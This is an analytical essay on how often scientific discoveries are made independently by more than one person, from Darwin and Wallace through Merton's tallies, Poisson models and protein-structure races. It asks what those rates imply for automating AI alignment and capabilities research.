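# What the frequency of simultaneous discovery implies for automating alignment research

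## What simultaneous discovery is and why it bears on automated research

Simultaneous discovery, also called multiple discovery, occurs when people or groups make the same discovery without knowing of each other's work. The theory of natural selection is among the best-documented cases. The English naturalist Charles Darwin had worked on the theory for twenty years without publishing it when, in June 1858, he received an essay by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace that set out the same idea. "I never saw a more striking coincidence," Darwin wrote in the letter *To Charles Lyell*. Within two weeks Lyell, a geologist, and the botanist Joseph Hooker had sent both men's papers to the Linnean Society of London. Their covering letter, *From J. D. Hooker and Charles Lyell to the Linnean Society*, vouched that the two men had worked "independently and unknown to one another".

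General relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, may have had only one discoverer. The mathematician David Hilbert presented essentially the same equations in Göttingen on 20 November 1915, five days before Einstein presented them in Berlin. But Hilbert was building on Einstein's theory, which Einstein had explained in six lectures at Göttingen that summer. Sauer also shows in *The Relativity of Discovery* (1998) that the first printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper did not yet contain the explicit form of Einstein's equations.

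Sociologists have collected cases like Darwin and Wallace since the early twentieth century, mostly to argue about genius. The cases now also bear on how much automated research systems could discover, since that depends partly on how much of discovery follows from what a field already knows. AI companies expect to build such systems. Lermen (2026) gathers some of the forecasts: OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts a fully automated research system made of many AI agents by 2028, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent probability that AI research and development will happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

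### Multiples, singletons and recombination

The sociologist Robert K. Merton popularised the terms "multiple" and "singleton". A multiple is a discovery that two or more people or groups make independently. A singleton is a discovery with only one known discoverer, whether a person or a group working together. Merton (1963) noted that all sorts of people, including Marxists and anti-Marxists, had pointed to multiples over the previous century and a half. Merton himself made the much stronger claim that "singletons, rather than multiples, are the exception requiring distinctive explanation" (quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, 2014).

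Simultaneous discoveries need not happen at the same time. Darwin had the idea of natural selection in October 1838 and Wallace in February 1858. Wallace stressed this gap in a speech at the fiftieth anniversary, printed in the Linnean Society's *Darwin-Wallace Celebration* (1908), because newspapers kept reporting that the two had made the discovery at the same time. Their publications nearly coincided only because Darwin had delayed his. Wallace said that if Darwin had published after ten, fifteen or even eighteen years, he himself would have had no part in the discovery. Historians would then count natural selection as a singleton, a discovery made by only one person.

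Singletons are hard to establish because once a result is in print, other people who were close to it usually drop the work and leave no trace. Scientists say they have been scooped when someone working independently on the same result publishes it first. A contributor to *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, observes that a singleton is hard to verify unless the discovery was then neglected for a long time, as Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity were. But several scientists rediscovered those laws decades later, which makes them a multiple.

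People also make the opposite mistake of counting a discovery as a multiple when the work wasn't independent. In the same discussion, one person removes general relativity from a list of candidate singletons because it had several independent discoverers, while another holds that Hilbert and the physicist Gunnar Nordström came close only because Einstein's ongoing work had influenced them. Sauer's reconstruction supports the second view, at least for Hilbert. Before counting two papers with the same equations and nearly the same date as a multiple, someone has to check whether the researchers had been in contact.

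A counterfactual discovery is one that would have come much later without the person who made it. A singleton is not necessarily counterfactual, since its only known discoverer may have been just a month ahead of the next person. Physicists and writers on physics disagree about whether general relativity was counterfactual. The Conversation ran an article titled *Without Einstein it would have taken decades longer to understand gravity*, while Carroll argues the opposite in *Why general relativity would've been discovered without Einstein*.

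Recombination means making a new idea by joining ideas or techniques that already exist. Natural selection is a good example. By Wallace's account, he and Darwin both joined the endless small differences between species that they had seen as collectors to the economist Thomas Malthus's account of the checks that hold populations down. General relativity fits in part. *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (Weinstein, 2023) describes how Einstein, who needed a geometry for his theory, asked his friend the mathematician Marcel Grossmann in the summer of 1912 whether a suitable one existed. Grossmann came back the next day with Riemannian geometry, which mathematicians had worked out in the previous century. Most of the pieces therefore existed by 1912, but Einstein took three more years to finish the theory, and in 1913 he rejected equations that he later regarded as essentially correct. Weinstein concludes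 that friends enriched the work but that the theory remained predominantly Einstein's creation.

Two kinds of AI research matter for the argument below. Capabilities research lets AI systems do more, or do it more cheaply, for instance by finding a better network design or better settings for a training run. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, lists failures that alignment research tries to prevent, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training).

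### The argument from multiples to automated research

People who move from the history of science to forecasts about AI rarely write out the whole argument. It has four steps:

1. Multiples are frequent, or they are rare.
2. Their frequency shows whether discoveries follow from inputs that many researchers share, such as published results, methods and open questions, or from unusual individuals.
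3. If shared inputs suffice, an AI system that holds all the inputs should make discoveries quickly, and many of them in parallel.
4. Alignment research and capabilities research may differ in how far this holds.

Estimates of how often multiples occur depend heavily on the counting method. A list of famous cases, such as Merton's catalogue, proves that multiples happen but gives no rate, because nobody knows how many discoveries the compiler looked at and left out. Measuring a rate requires a defined pool of discoveries to search. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) uses citation graphs, the records of which papers cite which, to find several papers that independently displace the same older reference. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, describes another approach, which Painter and colleagues applied to evolutionary medicine. They identified important new words in the field's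 articles, then looked for several papers that introduced the same new word at about the same time. The word usually already exists in another field, so this method picks out recombination and multiple discovery together. It also requires less similarity between papers, since two that borrow the same concept have less in common than two that prove the same theorem.

If the argument fails, I expect the main problem to be the inference from frequency to causes.

 

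*Classics in Historiography of Science* reconstructs Merton's reasoning, which starts from cases like the chemist Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries stayed unknown after his death until other people made them again. If different people reach the same result without access to each other's work, the peculiarities of one mind cannot explain it. This inference is sound, and it rules out the idea that only Cavendish could have made his discoveries. But it doesn't show how many people could have made them, which might be everyone in the field or a handful.

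Wallace's speech bears on this gap because he asked why so many of the greatest intellects of the time had failed at a problem that he and Darwin solved separately. Part of his answer was shared inputs: both had collected beetles when young, travelled in regions rich in species, and read Malthus. The rest was a "special turn of mind", a collector's delight in small outward differences, which Herbert Spencer and Thomas Huxley lacked despite their ability. Earlier writers had stated the principle of selection, but they didn't know enough about species, or weren't interested enough in the problem, to see what it explained. Wallace was recalling events from fifty years earlier and tended to be modest, so he may be wrong about the psychology. Still, the case shows that a multiple can depend on both shared inputs and unusual people.

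We therefore need more than counts of multiples to learn what causes them. Chance models help by predicting how many multiples would occur if researchers simply made independent attempts at the same problems. Studies of whether important papers combine existing ideas also help, as do histories of what happened when a discovery was lost or its discoverer came late.

Extending the argument from human scientists to AI systems requires a different sort of evidence, since no human scientist has ever had all of a field's inputs. Having them may not be enough. Wallace had read Malthus before going abroad but made the connection only years later, in what he described as a sudden recollection. Some inputs also do not exist until someone runs an experiment. *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress*, which draws on interviews with five AI researchers, raises the possibility that automated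 researchers could run many small experiments in parallel, but adds that some algorithms work only at large scale. An AI system with every published paper would still need to run those larger experiments.

The most direct evidence is what AI systems have discovered and how much of it people had to supply. Independence is again hard to establish here. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports on two groups that used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and submitted their papers three hours apart. The groups may have been independent of each other, but because they shared a model, the coincidence is weaker evidence that anyone could have found the result.

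A small field will produce few simultaneous discoveries whatever its problems are like, so we may learn little about alignment and capabilities problems by comparing how often researchers in each field scoop one another. A better guide may be how easily someone can tell that a result is good. Chen and colleagues point out that public benchmarks already measure many alignment failures, but that it is hard to measure whether automation speeds up progress towards aligned AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, compares much alignment work to biology, physics or computer science, where people have a decent record of evaluating results, but he identifies another kind of alignment work for which that record offers no such reassurance.

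Anthropic has built AI agents, which it calls automated alignment researchers (AARs), that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments with little human direction. It says it aims to give them well-specified problems so that people are free for vaguer, riskier work. Success on the well-specified problems would be evidence that AARs can solve problems of that kind, but much weaker evidence that they can do the vaguer work.

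### The opposite reading: duplicated work

Frequent simultaneous discovery also supports a less hopeful conclusion about automation. If ten groups independently find the same thing, science gains one discovery for the work of ten. Adding researchers with the same inputs may mostly duplicate the same next result, in which case millions of AI researchers would advance a field much less than their number suggests.

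A toy calculation shows how closely the two readings are related. Suppose a field has ten open problems, any researcher can solve any of them, and each independently picks one at random. With n researchers, the expected number of problems solved is 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), because each researcher has a 0.9 chance of not picking a given problem.

| Researchers | Problems solved, on average | Solved by two or more researchers | Problems solved per researcher |
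|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 2.6 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 6.1 | 0.44 |

Doubling the researchers from ten to twenty adds only 2.3 solved problems, while the share of solved problems that are multiples rises from about 40 percent to about 70 percent. The example assumes that progress doesn't require geniuses, which is hopeful, but the same assumption leads researchers to duplicate each other's work. In the row for three researchers, only about one solved problem in ten is a multiple, even though every researcher could have solved every problem. A low rate of multiples is therefore poor evidence that discoveries need special people.

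The calculation exaggerates the waste in some respects. Researchers talk to each other and avoid crowded problems, and solving one problem usually opens others. Duplicates also differ in content. Darwin had spent twenty years on natural selection, compared with Wallace's week, and he told Lyell that his book would keep its value because the labour lay in applying the theory. Making a discovery sooner also has some value, even if a rival would have made it later. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion imagines a science in which the important discoveries must come in sequence, one a year. Making this year's discovery a year early then brings every later one forward by a year.

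Crowding could be worse or better among AI researchers than among human ones. Copies of one model have the same training and may well favour the same ideas, so a million of them left to choose for themselves could all work on the same few problems. But a single operator can assign them to different problems, which nobody can do with rival human laboratories. To find out whether crowding is worse or better, we would need to measure how much research output rises with the number of parallel agents and how often the agents produce the same idea.

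## 1922 to 1986: lists of multiples and the first chance models

In March 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which lists nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Others had compiled shorter lists, and the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber had argued from similar cases in 1917. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) credits Kroeber, and especially Ogburn and Thomas, with making it a standard hypothesis among sociologists that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem.

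According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, Ogburn drew up a set of "great questions" when fairly young, and one of them was whether great men influence the course of change independently of social forces. In their article, Ogburn and Thomas answered mostly no. An invention needs able people and existing elements to build from. They reasoned that inborn ability in a large population hardly changes from one century to the next, while the stock of elements keeps growing, so the growing stock must explain why inventions become more frequent. Their example was the steamboat. Once people had boats and steam engines, someone was going to combine them, and several people did.

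This is the simplest form of the recombination view of invention, but the list can't show that boats and steam engines were enough to produce the steamboat. Testing that would require looking for times and places where both existed and nobody combined them, which a list of multiples doesn't include.

Ogburn and Thomas found their cases by going through histories of the sciences and of practical invention and noting where more than one person had a claim. They knew that some cases were hard to judge. For instance, Immanuel Kant and Pierre-Simon Laplace both proposed that the solar system formed from a cloud of matter, but Laplace worked the idea out in much more scientific detail. The list could also include only cases that historians had noticed.

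### Merton's 264 cases

Merton returned to the subject in 1961 with a longer list of 264 multiples, compiled with Elinor Barber. *Is Science Inevitable?* dates them to between 1600 and 1950. The tally is usually quoted as 179 doublets (discoveries with two independent discoverers), 51 triplets and 17 quadruplets, which leaves 17 with five or more discoverers.

Merton, as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, claimed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including the ones that look like singletons. On this view, a typical singleton would have been discovered again independently if the first discovery had not been published. The historian John Hedley Brooke calls such discoveries "forestalled multiples". He counts the behaviour of scientists among Merton's more plausible arguments for them, since scientists hurry and would have little reason to if they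 expected nobody else to make their discovery.

Plenty of evidence shows that scientists do hurry. Merton describes scientists who keep quiet about early results and then publish prematurely to be first. He quotes followers of the social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon complaining in the late 1820s that men of science were haunted by the thought of a competitor on the same ground. By the 1950s, one function of the Bio-Sciences Information Exchange in the United States was to spare researchers the distress of finding, with a manuscript ready to send, that someone else had already done the work. This shows that scientists think being scooped is a real danger. It is weaker evidence about how many singletons had a rival close behind, since a small chance of losing years of work is enough to make people anxious.

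Merton accepted that geniuses exist and matter. He proposed that a genius is someone whose discoveries other people would eventually have made too, but that it would have taken many people to make them. His best example was the physicist Lord Kelvin, who by Merton's count took part in at least 32 multiples, shared with 30 other scientists in all. Together those scientists covered the 32 discoveries, though none of them could have replaced Kelvin alone.

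If Merton is right, talent and numbers can substitute for each other. Any plan to replace a few brilliant researchers with very many ordinary ones depends on that assumption. But Merton doesn't say how many lesser scientists it takes to match a great one, or how long they would need. His "considerable array" could mean thirty people or three thousand. Kelvin's multiples also provide no evidence about any discoveries of his that nobody else came near.

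Merton was more careful about inevitability than his reputation suggests. In the 1963 paper he writes that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that are "still poorly identified". Historians know who solved a problem but usually not who worked on it and failed, so nobody knows how many scientists a problem needs, or how good they must be, before a solution becomes likely. Chance models were an attempt to estimate those unrecorded failures.

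### Price's apples and the Poisson formula

*Little Science, Big Science* (1963), by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, compares discoveries to a thousand apples on a tree. A thousand blindfolded people stand under it, and each reaches up once at random. Some apples end up with no hand on them, some with one, and some with two or more, which represent multiples. Nobody has any special talent, and the apples are all equally easy to reach, so the multiples come from chance alone.

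Each of the 1,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of touching a given apple, so an apple gets one hand on average. The expected numbers are about 368 apples with no hand, 368 with one, 184 with two, 61 with three and 15 with four. For such a crude model, the last three are surprisingly close to the 179 doublets, 51 triplets and 17 quadruplets that Merton had found.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, in *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his own papers, describes how he tested Price's model in 1978 against both Merton's list and the 1922 one. The model assumes that researchers make n independent attempts at a discovery, and that each attempt has the same small chance p of success. The average number of successes is then μ = n × p. When n is large and p is small, the probability of exactly k successes is very close to

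P(k) = μᵏ × e^(−μ) / k!

which is the Poisson distribution. Here k = 0 is a discovery that nobody makes, k = 1 is a singleton, and anything from k = 2 upwards is a multiple. Price's tree is the case μ = 1.

A list of multiples leaves out discoveries that only one person made and potential discoveries that nobody made, so averaging the number of discoverers per entry doesn't give μ. But the ratio between neighbouring rows does, because in the Poisson formula P(3)/P(2) = μ/3. Merton's tally has 51 triplets and 179 doublets, a ratio of 0.285, so μ is about 0.86. The formula can then estimate the zero and one rows, which no historian could observe.

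| Independent discoverers | Merton's tally | Price's tree (μ = 1) | Poisson with μ from triplets and doublets (0.86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | unknown | 368 | 490 |
| 1 | unknown | 368 | 419 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 4 | 2 |

In the last column, researchers had about 1,150 discoveries within reach and made about 660 of them. Roughly 240 of those, or 37 percent, were multiples. Nobody made the other 490 or so, more than two in five of the discoveries within reach. Simonton therefore disagreed with the social determinists, who hold that the state of knowledge makes discoveries inevitable. If the model is right, the probability of a discovery is low enough that a large share are never made, so the course of science is largely undetermined. He also argued against the theory of great geniuses, since luck played such a large part in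 his results that neither theory looked tenable.

Two numbers, 179 and 51, are little evidence for this conclusion. Everything in the first two rows is extrapolated, and discoveries that were never made can't be counted.

### One rate does not fit

If a single μ governs all discoveries, any two neighbouring rows of the table should give roughly the same estimate of μ. The ratio of quadruplets to triplets, for example, should equal μ/4. In Merton's tally that ratio is 17/51, or one third, which makes μ about 1.33, not 0.86. With the higher value, 52 percent of the discoveries people make would be multiples instead of 37 percent, and only about a quarter of possible discoveries would go unmade instead of 43 percent. The fit is even worse in the bottom row, where μ = 0.86 implies two discoveries with five or more discoverers and Merton had 17.

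Simonton reported that the Poisson distribution predicts almost all the variation in both lists, mostly because doublets dominate the counts. If the four rows that Merton could observe are compared with the last column of the table, the fit explains nearly 99 percent of the variation by the usual measure, even though it misses the bottom row by a factor of eight. A model that gets the 179 doublets about right and then falls off steeply will almost always score well on that measure. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) compared the tails directly and found them too long for a Poisson distribution.

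The natural explanation is that discoveries differ in their rates. Some problems attract many researchers, while others are nearly impossible for anyone outside a small group. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, by Robin Whitty, gives examples of both. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann outlined an approach to the distribution of prime numbers, and in 1896 two mathematicians independently completed a proof of the prime number theorem. Whitty calls an advance like Riemann's an "unlocking idea" and considers simultaneous proofs unsurprising after one. His example of the second kind is a 1977 conjecture about colouring graphs (networks of points and lines), which Tom Fowler proved in 1998. Fowler's proof depends on a large body of difficult theory that few people could use, and those few coordinated their work. Whitty judges that a simultaneous proof was very unlikely.

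Mixing high and low rates produces the pattern in Merton's tally. Discoveries with three discoverers come disproportionately from the crowded problems, and those with four come even more so. Each step down the table therefore gives a higher estimate of μ.

The same reasoning implies that singletons come from a less crowded set than doublets do, which matters more for the overall rate. The value of μ that fits singletons and doublets should then be at most 0.86, which implies at least 419 singletons alongside Merton's 264 multiples. On those assumptions, the share of multiples is at most 39 percent and could be far lower.

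The ceiling holds only if Merton and Barber caught doublets as reliably as triplets, and they probably didn't. Simonton concluded that the lists may greatly underestimate the number of multiples, especially those with few contributors. Correcting for this lowers the estimated share of multiples. If the compilers caught two thirds of the triplets but only half of the doublets, for example, μ falls to 0.64 and the share of multiples falls from 37 percent to 29 percent. The corrected number of multiples is higher than the number listed, but the formula implies a proportionally larger increase in singletons.

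A cruder comparison gives a much lower figure. For a 1975 study, Simonton tabulated 12,761 major scientific contributions made between 800 BC and 1900. By 1979 he had a list of 579 multiples. Even if all of these were among the 12,761, they would make up only 4.5 percent, close to the 3 percent or so that some modern surveys find. If the Poisson figure of 37 percent were right, the larger collection would contain about 4,700 multiples, eight times as many as Simonton had found. The two collections cover different periods and differ in what they count as one contribution, so the comparison can't establish which figure is right, but it does show that the 37 percent depends heavily on the formula.

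### Contagion, and a second round of tests

Simonton's 1979 paper used the 579 multiples and data on 789 scientists and inventors to compare three explanations: genius, chance, and the zeitgeist, meaning the intellectual climate of the time. He examined the distribution of multiples overall and within disciplines, and whether eminent people took part in more multiples or made the discovery first. By his summary, the chance theory did best and the zeitgeist theory came second.

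The eminence tests are hard to interpret because eminent scientists may take part in many multiples either through great ability or just by working on many problems. Merton would have expected the same result, since in his account one genius makes discoveries that many other people make between them.

In *Historical Distributions of Multiple Discoveries and Theories of Scientific Change* (1983), the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner questioned a different assumption of Price's model, that everyone makes their attempt at the same time. Scientists hear about each other's results and then stop working on the problem. Brannigan and Wanner therefore proposed a "contagious" Poisson model, in which the chance that someone else makes a discovery depends on how many people have already made it. When news of a discovery discourages further attempts, the contagion is negative, and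 each discovery makes the next less likely.

This is more realistic, and it expresses Merton's idea of forestalled multiples mathematically. But on its own it makes the fit to Merton's tally worse. If each success lowers the chance of another, the estimate of μ should fall from one row to the next, but in the tally it rises from 0.86 to 1.33. News of a discovery may well have cut many multiples short, but something else must have produced the long tail.

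Positive contagion, in which each event makes another more likely, would have this effect. Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Re-inventing Willis* describes a model of it that the mathematician Andrei Markov introduced in 1907. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely on the next draw. In science, a promising partial result might draw more people to a problem in a similar way. But a process of this kind can produce exactly the same final distribution as a mixture of crowded and uncrowded problems without contagion, so a tally of how many discoverers each discovery had can't distinguish the two. Telling them apart would require the dates of the discoveries and some record of who had heard what.

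Simonton defended the simpler model in 1986. His point was fair, because contagion of either sort is still a chance process, and an extra parameter nearly always improves a curve's fit to a few data points.

### What counts as the same discovery

All these models take the tally as given. I think the critics who worried about the tally itself have the stronger case, because small changes in it greatly change the models' results.

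*Final Multiple Discovery* (2026), an overview of the subject, counts the light bulb as a doublet, crediting Joseph Swan and Thomas Edison, but Clancy's list also includes Alexander Lodygin in Russia, which would make it a triplet. If Merton and Barber had found one more discoverer for each of ten of their 179 doublets, the estimate of μ would rise from 0.86 to 1.08, and the share of multiples from 37 to 45 percent.

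The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that lists like these confuse a class of inventions with its members. "The steamboat" is a class, but the boats that different inventors built were different machines, and some worked much better than others. The share of inventions that count as multiples can range from almost none to almost all, depending on how broadly one describes them.

Theories have the same problem. Historians often cite the conservation of energy as a discovery that many people made at about the same time. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* quotes Thomas Kuhn, who disagreed. He saw the "rapid and often disorderly emergence" of the elements from which others soon put the theory together. The people on the list had found different pieces, and they look like co-discoverers only to someone who already knows the finished theory.

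Whitty hopes that mathematics can do better, since a theorem is more definite than a theory. This helps only partly, because results credited as the same theorem can still differ. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin share the credit for a founding theorem of computational complexity, but Whitty describes Levin's result as only "roughly equivalent" to Cook's. A theorem on the largest flow a network can carry appeared in an American report in 1954 and in a Bratislava thesis in 1956, but the thesis proved a restricted version.

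Even one pair of authors can count the same case both ways. Simkin and Roychowdhury compare a model that the statistician Udny Yule devised to explain the sizes of biological genera with one that Herbert Simon devised to explain word frequencies. They show how to turn each model into the other and conclude that the models are "two ways of looking at the same thing", but they count them as different in their closing tally of re-inventions. Either choice is defensible. The mathematics is closely related, but Simon's basic model always gives a power law with an exponent above 2. Fitting the data on genera required an exponent of about 1.5, which Yule's original model could produce.

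### What counts as independent

Independence is just as hard to establish when everyone involved is still alive to ask. In one case from Merton's paper, Sigmund Freud was experimenting with cocaine in 1884 and guessed that it might be useful for the eye. He then left to visit his fiancée and asked a friend, the ophthalmologist Leopold Königstein, to look into it. By the time Freud returned, Carl Koller, another friend he had talked to about cocaine, had done the decisive experiment and discovered local anaesthesia.

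Königstein claimed a share of the credit, and he and Koller each chose an arbitrator. Königstein's arbitrator, Freud, voted to credit Koller alone, while Koller's voted to recognise Königstein as well. So the people closest to the events couldn't agree on whether it was a singleton or a doublet, and if it was a doublet, both discoverers had got the suggestion from the same person. Someone reading a history of surgery decades later would be unlikely to settle the question.

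Freud doubted that people can tell whether they reached an idea independently. In a passage that Merton quotes, Freud says that careful investigation turns up forgotten sources behind ideas that seemed original, and that this had happened with many of his own. He made an exception for the central part of his theory of dreams, which he thought he and the writer Josef Popper-Lynkeus had reached independently, though Popper-Lynkeus had put it in a story.

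Independence tends to be most certain when the discoverers had least in common. Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland and Seki Takakazu in Japan both found what are now called the Bernoulli numbers, and their works were published posthumously, Bernoulli's in 1713 and Seki's in 1712. Whitty reports that two scholars looked for contact between the two mathematical cultures and concluded that the discoveries were independent. They also thought the discovery too specific to follow from any general trend in the science. By contrast, Joseph Wedderburn and Leonard Dickson proved at nearly the same time that every finite division ring is commutative, a basic result of modern algebra. Whitty considers this theorem inevitable in hindsight, but the two men were at the same institution and in close contact during the critical period.

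Multiples are difficult to use as evidence of shared inputs because the researchers who share the most inputs usually know each other, or know the same people, so their multiples are the least certain to be independent. Multiples are most clearly independent when the researchers had no contact, but it's much less clear which inputs those researchers shared.

Merton answered the complaint that lists contain only multiples by arguing that singletons are mostly forestalled multiples, which others would have discovered too if publication hadn't stopped them. On that view, adding singletons to the list wouldn't count against his hypothesis, but it's hard to see what would. Merton seems to have noticed this, since he called it an "apparently incorrigible hypothesis". Lost discoveries offer a better test, because publication can't have deterred anyone from making them again. Cavendish's unpublished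 work is therefore better evidence for Merton than another hundred doublets would be.

In a later book, Simonton argues that the explanations are compatible, with chance combination of ideas as the primary cause of discovery and logic, genius and the zeitgeist mainly helping or constraining it. This is sensible, but a theory that includes all four explanations is also hard to refute by counting multiples.

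### Why a good fit suits both chance and inevitability

Even if the Poisson model had fitted perfectly, it wouldn't have distinguished chance from inevitability, because its only parameter is μ, the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds.

If researchers make 1,000 attempts on a problem and each has a 0.3 percent chance of success, the expected number of successes, μ, is 3, and the probability that somebody succeeds is 95 percent. The discovery is close to inevitable for the field, even though any one researcher's success is almost pure luck. The model also accommodates Merton's geniuses, because a person who makes fifty good attempts adds as much to μ as fifty people who make one each.

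The two views differ in the size of μ, which depends on the length of the period. A value of 0.86 leaves 43 percent of discoveries unmade, which is why Simonton thought progress so uncertain. But a discovery missed in one period can still be made in the next. If each new period brings the same number of attempts at the discoveries that remain, only 18 percent are still unmade after two periods, and about 1 percent after five. A determinist can therefore accept all of Simonton's numbers and say that the discoveries were merely late.

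The model also quantifies an argument Merton made in 1963 against officials who wanted to eliminate "wasteful duplication" in research. He thought eliminating it might be reasonable for routine problems, but that for basic ones it could reduce the chance of getting any solution. With μ at 0.86, researchers solve 57 percent of the problems within reach, and 21 percent of the problems end in a multiple. Halving the number of attempts reduces multiples to 7 percent, but it also reduces the problems solved to 35 percent. Doubling the attempts raises the problems solved to 82 percent, and more than half of all problems then end in a multiple. Merton asked how much redundancy would be best and admitted that he couldn't calculate it. That calculation requires knowing μ for the problems in question, which can't be determined from the historical lists.

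## 1966 to 2022: measured rates of independent discovery

The historical lists left out singletons, so the Poisson estimates had to extrapolate their number. Counting singletons directly requires a complete record or a random sample of the discoveries in some field, collected without regard to whether anyone duplicated them.

Even with a census, the rate depends on whether one counts discoveries or projects. Suppose a field makes 100 discoveries and three of them are doublets. Then 3 percent of its discoveries are multiples, but of its 103 finished projects, six (5.8 percent) had a rival and three (2.9 percent) lost to one. These rates are easy to mistake for one another.

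### Hagstrom's survey

In the spring of 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked American scientists whether anyone had beaten them to a result. More than 60 percent said this had happened to them at least once, and about a third worried that it would happen with their current work. He published the answers in *Competition in Science* (1974).

Clancy gives more detailed figures from Hagstrom's survey of 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Other researchers had scooped 63 percent of the respondents at least once and 16 percent more than once, and 1.2 percent said someone had already scooped their current project. If people are on average halfway through a project when surveyed, the chance of being scooped on any given project is about twice that 1.2 percent, or roughly 2.5 percent.

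The rate of 2.5 percent per project is probably a little low. Scientists who had dropped a project after being scooped would have told Hagstrom about their next project instead. The career figures also suggest a higher rate. At 2.5 percent, a scientist would need about 39 projects to have a 63 percent chance of being scooped at least once, which is a lot for a typical mathematician. With 20 projects, the rate would have to be nearly 5 percent.

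The figure for repeated scoops is surprisingly low. If scoops were random and 37 percent of scientists had never been scooped, the Poisson formula predicts that 26 percent would have been scooped at least twice, but Hagstrom found 16 percent. Some specialties are far more crowded than others, which should make repeated scoops more common than the formula predicts. Perhaps scientists forget some scoops, or perhaps they leave crowded specialties. *Competition in Science* also found that competition leads scientists to change specialties.

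### A census of protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, mostly by crystallizing them and building a model from the way the crystals scatter x-rays. Journals require them to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive keeps the deposit secret, even from the journal's reviewers, until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If no paper appears, the archive releases the structure after a year.

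*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses these dates to identify races that neither team knew about. It counts team A as having scooped team B if A's structure became public after B had deposited its own but before B's became public. In that case, B finished its work before it could see A's. The paper treats two structures as the same discovery if their proteins' amino acid sequences are at least 50 percent similar.

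In one race, two teams worked out the structure of a complex of two proteins involved in breaking down toxins. A team at Leiden University collected its x-ray data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure first, on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden. Irvine's structure became public in June and Leiden's in August. The Leiden scientists learned of the other paper while their own was under review, and wrote that the two arrangements were "essentially identical".

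Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races from 1999 to 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5 percent. The chance that a finished project lost a race was 2.9 percent. Clancy, who worked from an earlier draft, gives 2.9 percent as the share of proteins with more than one discoverer. The true share is probably higher, because many of the deposits are follow-up work on proteins already solved. Dividing the 1,611 races by the archive's roughly 30,000 groups of similar proteins gives a little over 5 percent. This estimate is rough because the groups include proteins from outside the study period and one group may contain more than one race.

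These numbers leave out the closest races. To have a clear winner in each race, Hill and Stein dropped pairs that became public less than two weeks apart and pairs that a journal published side by side, although these are the most nearly simultaneous discoveries. Their main count also omits teams that lost before depositing anything. In a separate analysis, they identified 1,778 teams that had collected x-ray data, saw a rival publish, and finished anyway, compared with 979 teams that lost after depositing. If the same ratio holds throughout, rivals scooped about 8 percent of projects at some point after data collection. Counting teams that gave up would raise the figure further, but they left no record.

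The two economists also asked structural biologists to estimate the chance that a rival would scoop a very promising project between submission and publication. The average answer was 27 percent, while the figure for comparable projects in the archive was 8 percent. Some of the gap may come from papers that overlap in ways the archive doesn't record. But if scientists overestimate the risk by a factor of three, their hurry is even weaker evidence for Merton's forestalled multiples.

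### Words, citations and patents

Few fields have an archive like this, so other researchers have looked for traces of multiples in published work. Painter and colleagues tracked important new words in evolutionary medicine papers published from 2007 to 2011. According to Clancy, 3,488 new technical words stayed in use, and 197 of them, or 5.6 percent, first appeared in two or more papers in the same year. Some of those papers shared an author, so Clancy guesses that the real rate is 2 or 3 percent.

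Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, used the way scientists share credit to look for simultaneous discoveries. When two teams make the same discovery, later authors tend to cite both papers together, so Bikard searched for pairs of papers that repeatedly appear next to each other in the same citation, and found 10,927. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, Bikard explains that users can set their own threshold for what counts as a twin, using measures such as text similarity and the months between publication.

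Bikard's collection is useful for comparing what happened to each twin, but it doesn't give a rate. PubMed, the database he searched, holds about 29.3 million papers, which would put the rate below four pairs per 10,000 papers. But a paper could qualify only if it had at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both twins was available. The rate is about 0.4 percent if one paper in ten meets those conditions, and nearly 4 percent if one in a hundred does. The method also misses researchers who lost the race and never published, or whom nobody cited.

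Patents give the lowest rate. Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied earlier. When independent parties claimed the same invention at nearly the same time, the patent office opened a case called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Clancy counts 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014, or 0.02 percent of about 6.3 million successful applications. This count excludes inventors who solved the same problem with somewhat different machines, because an interference required matching claims.

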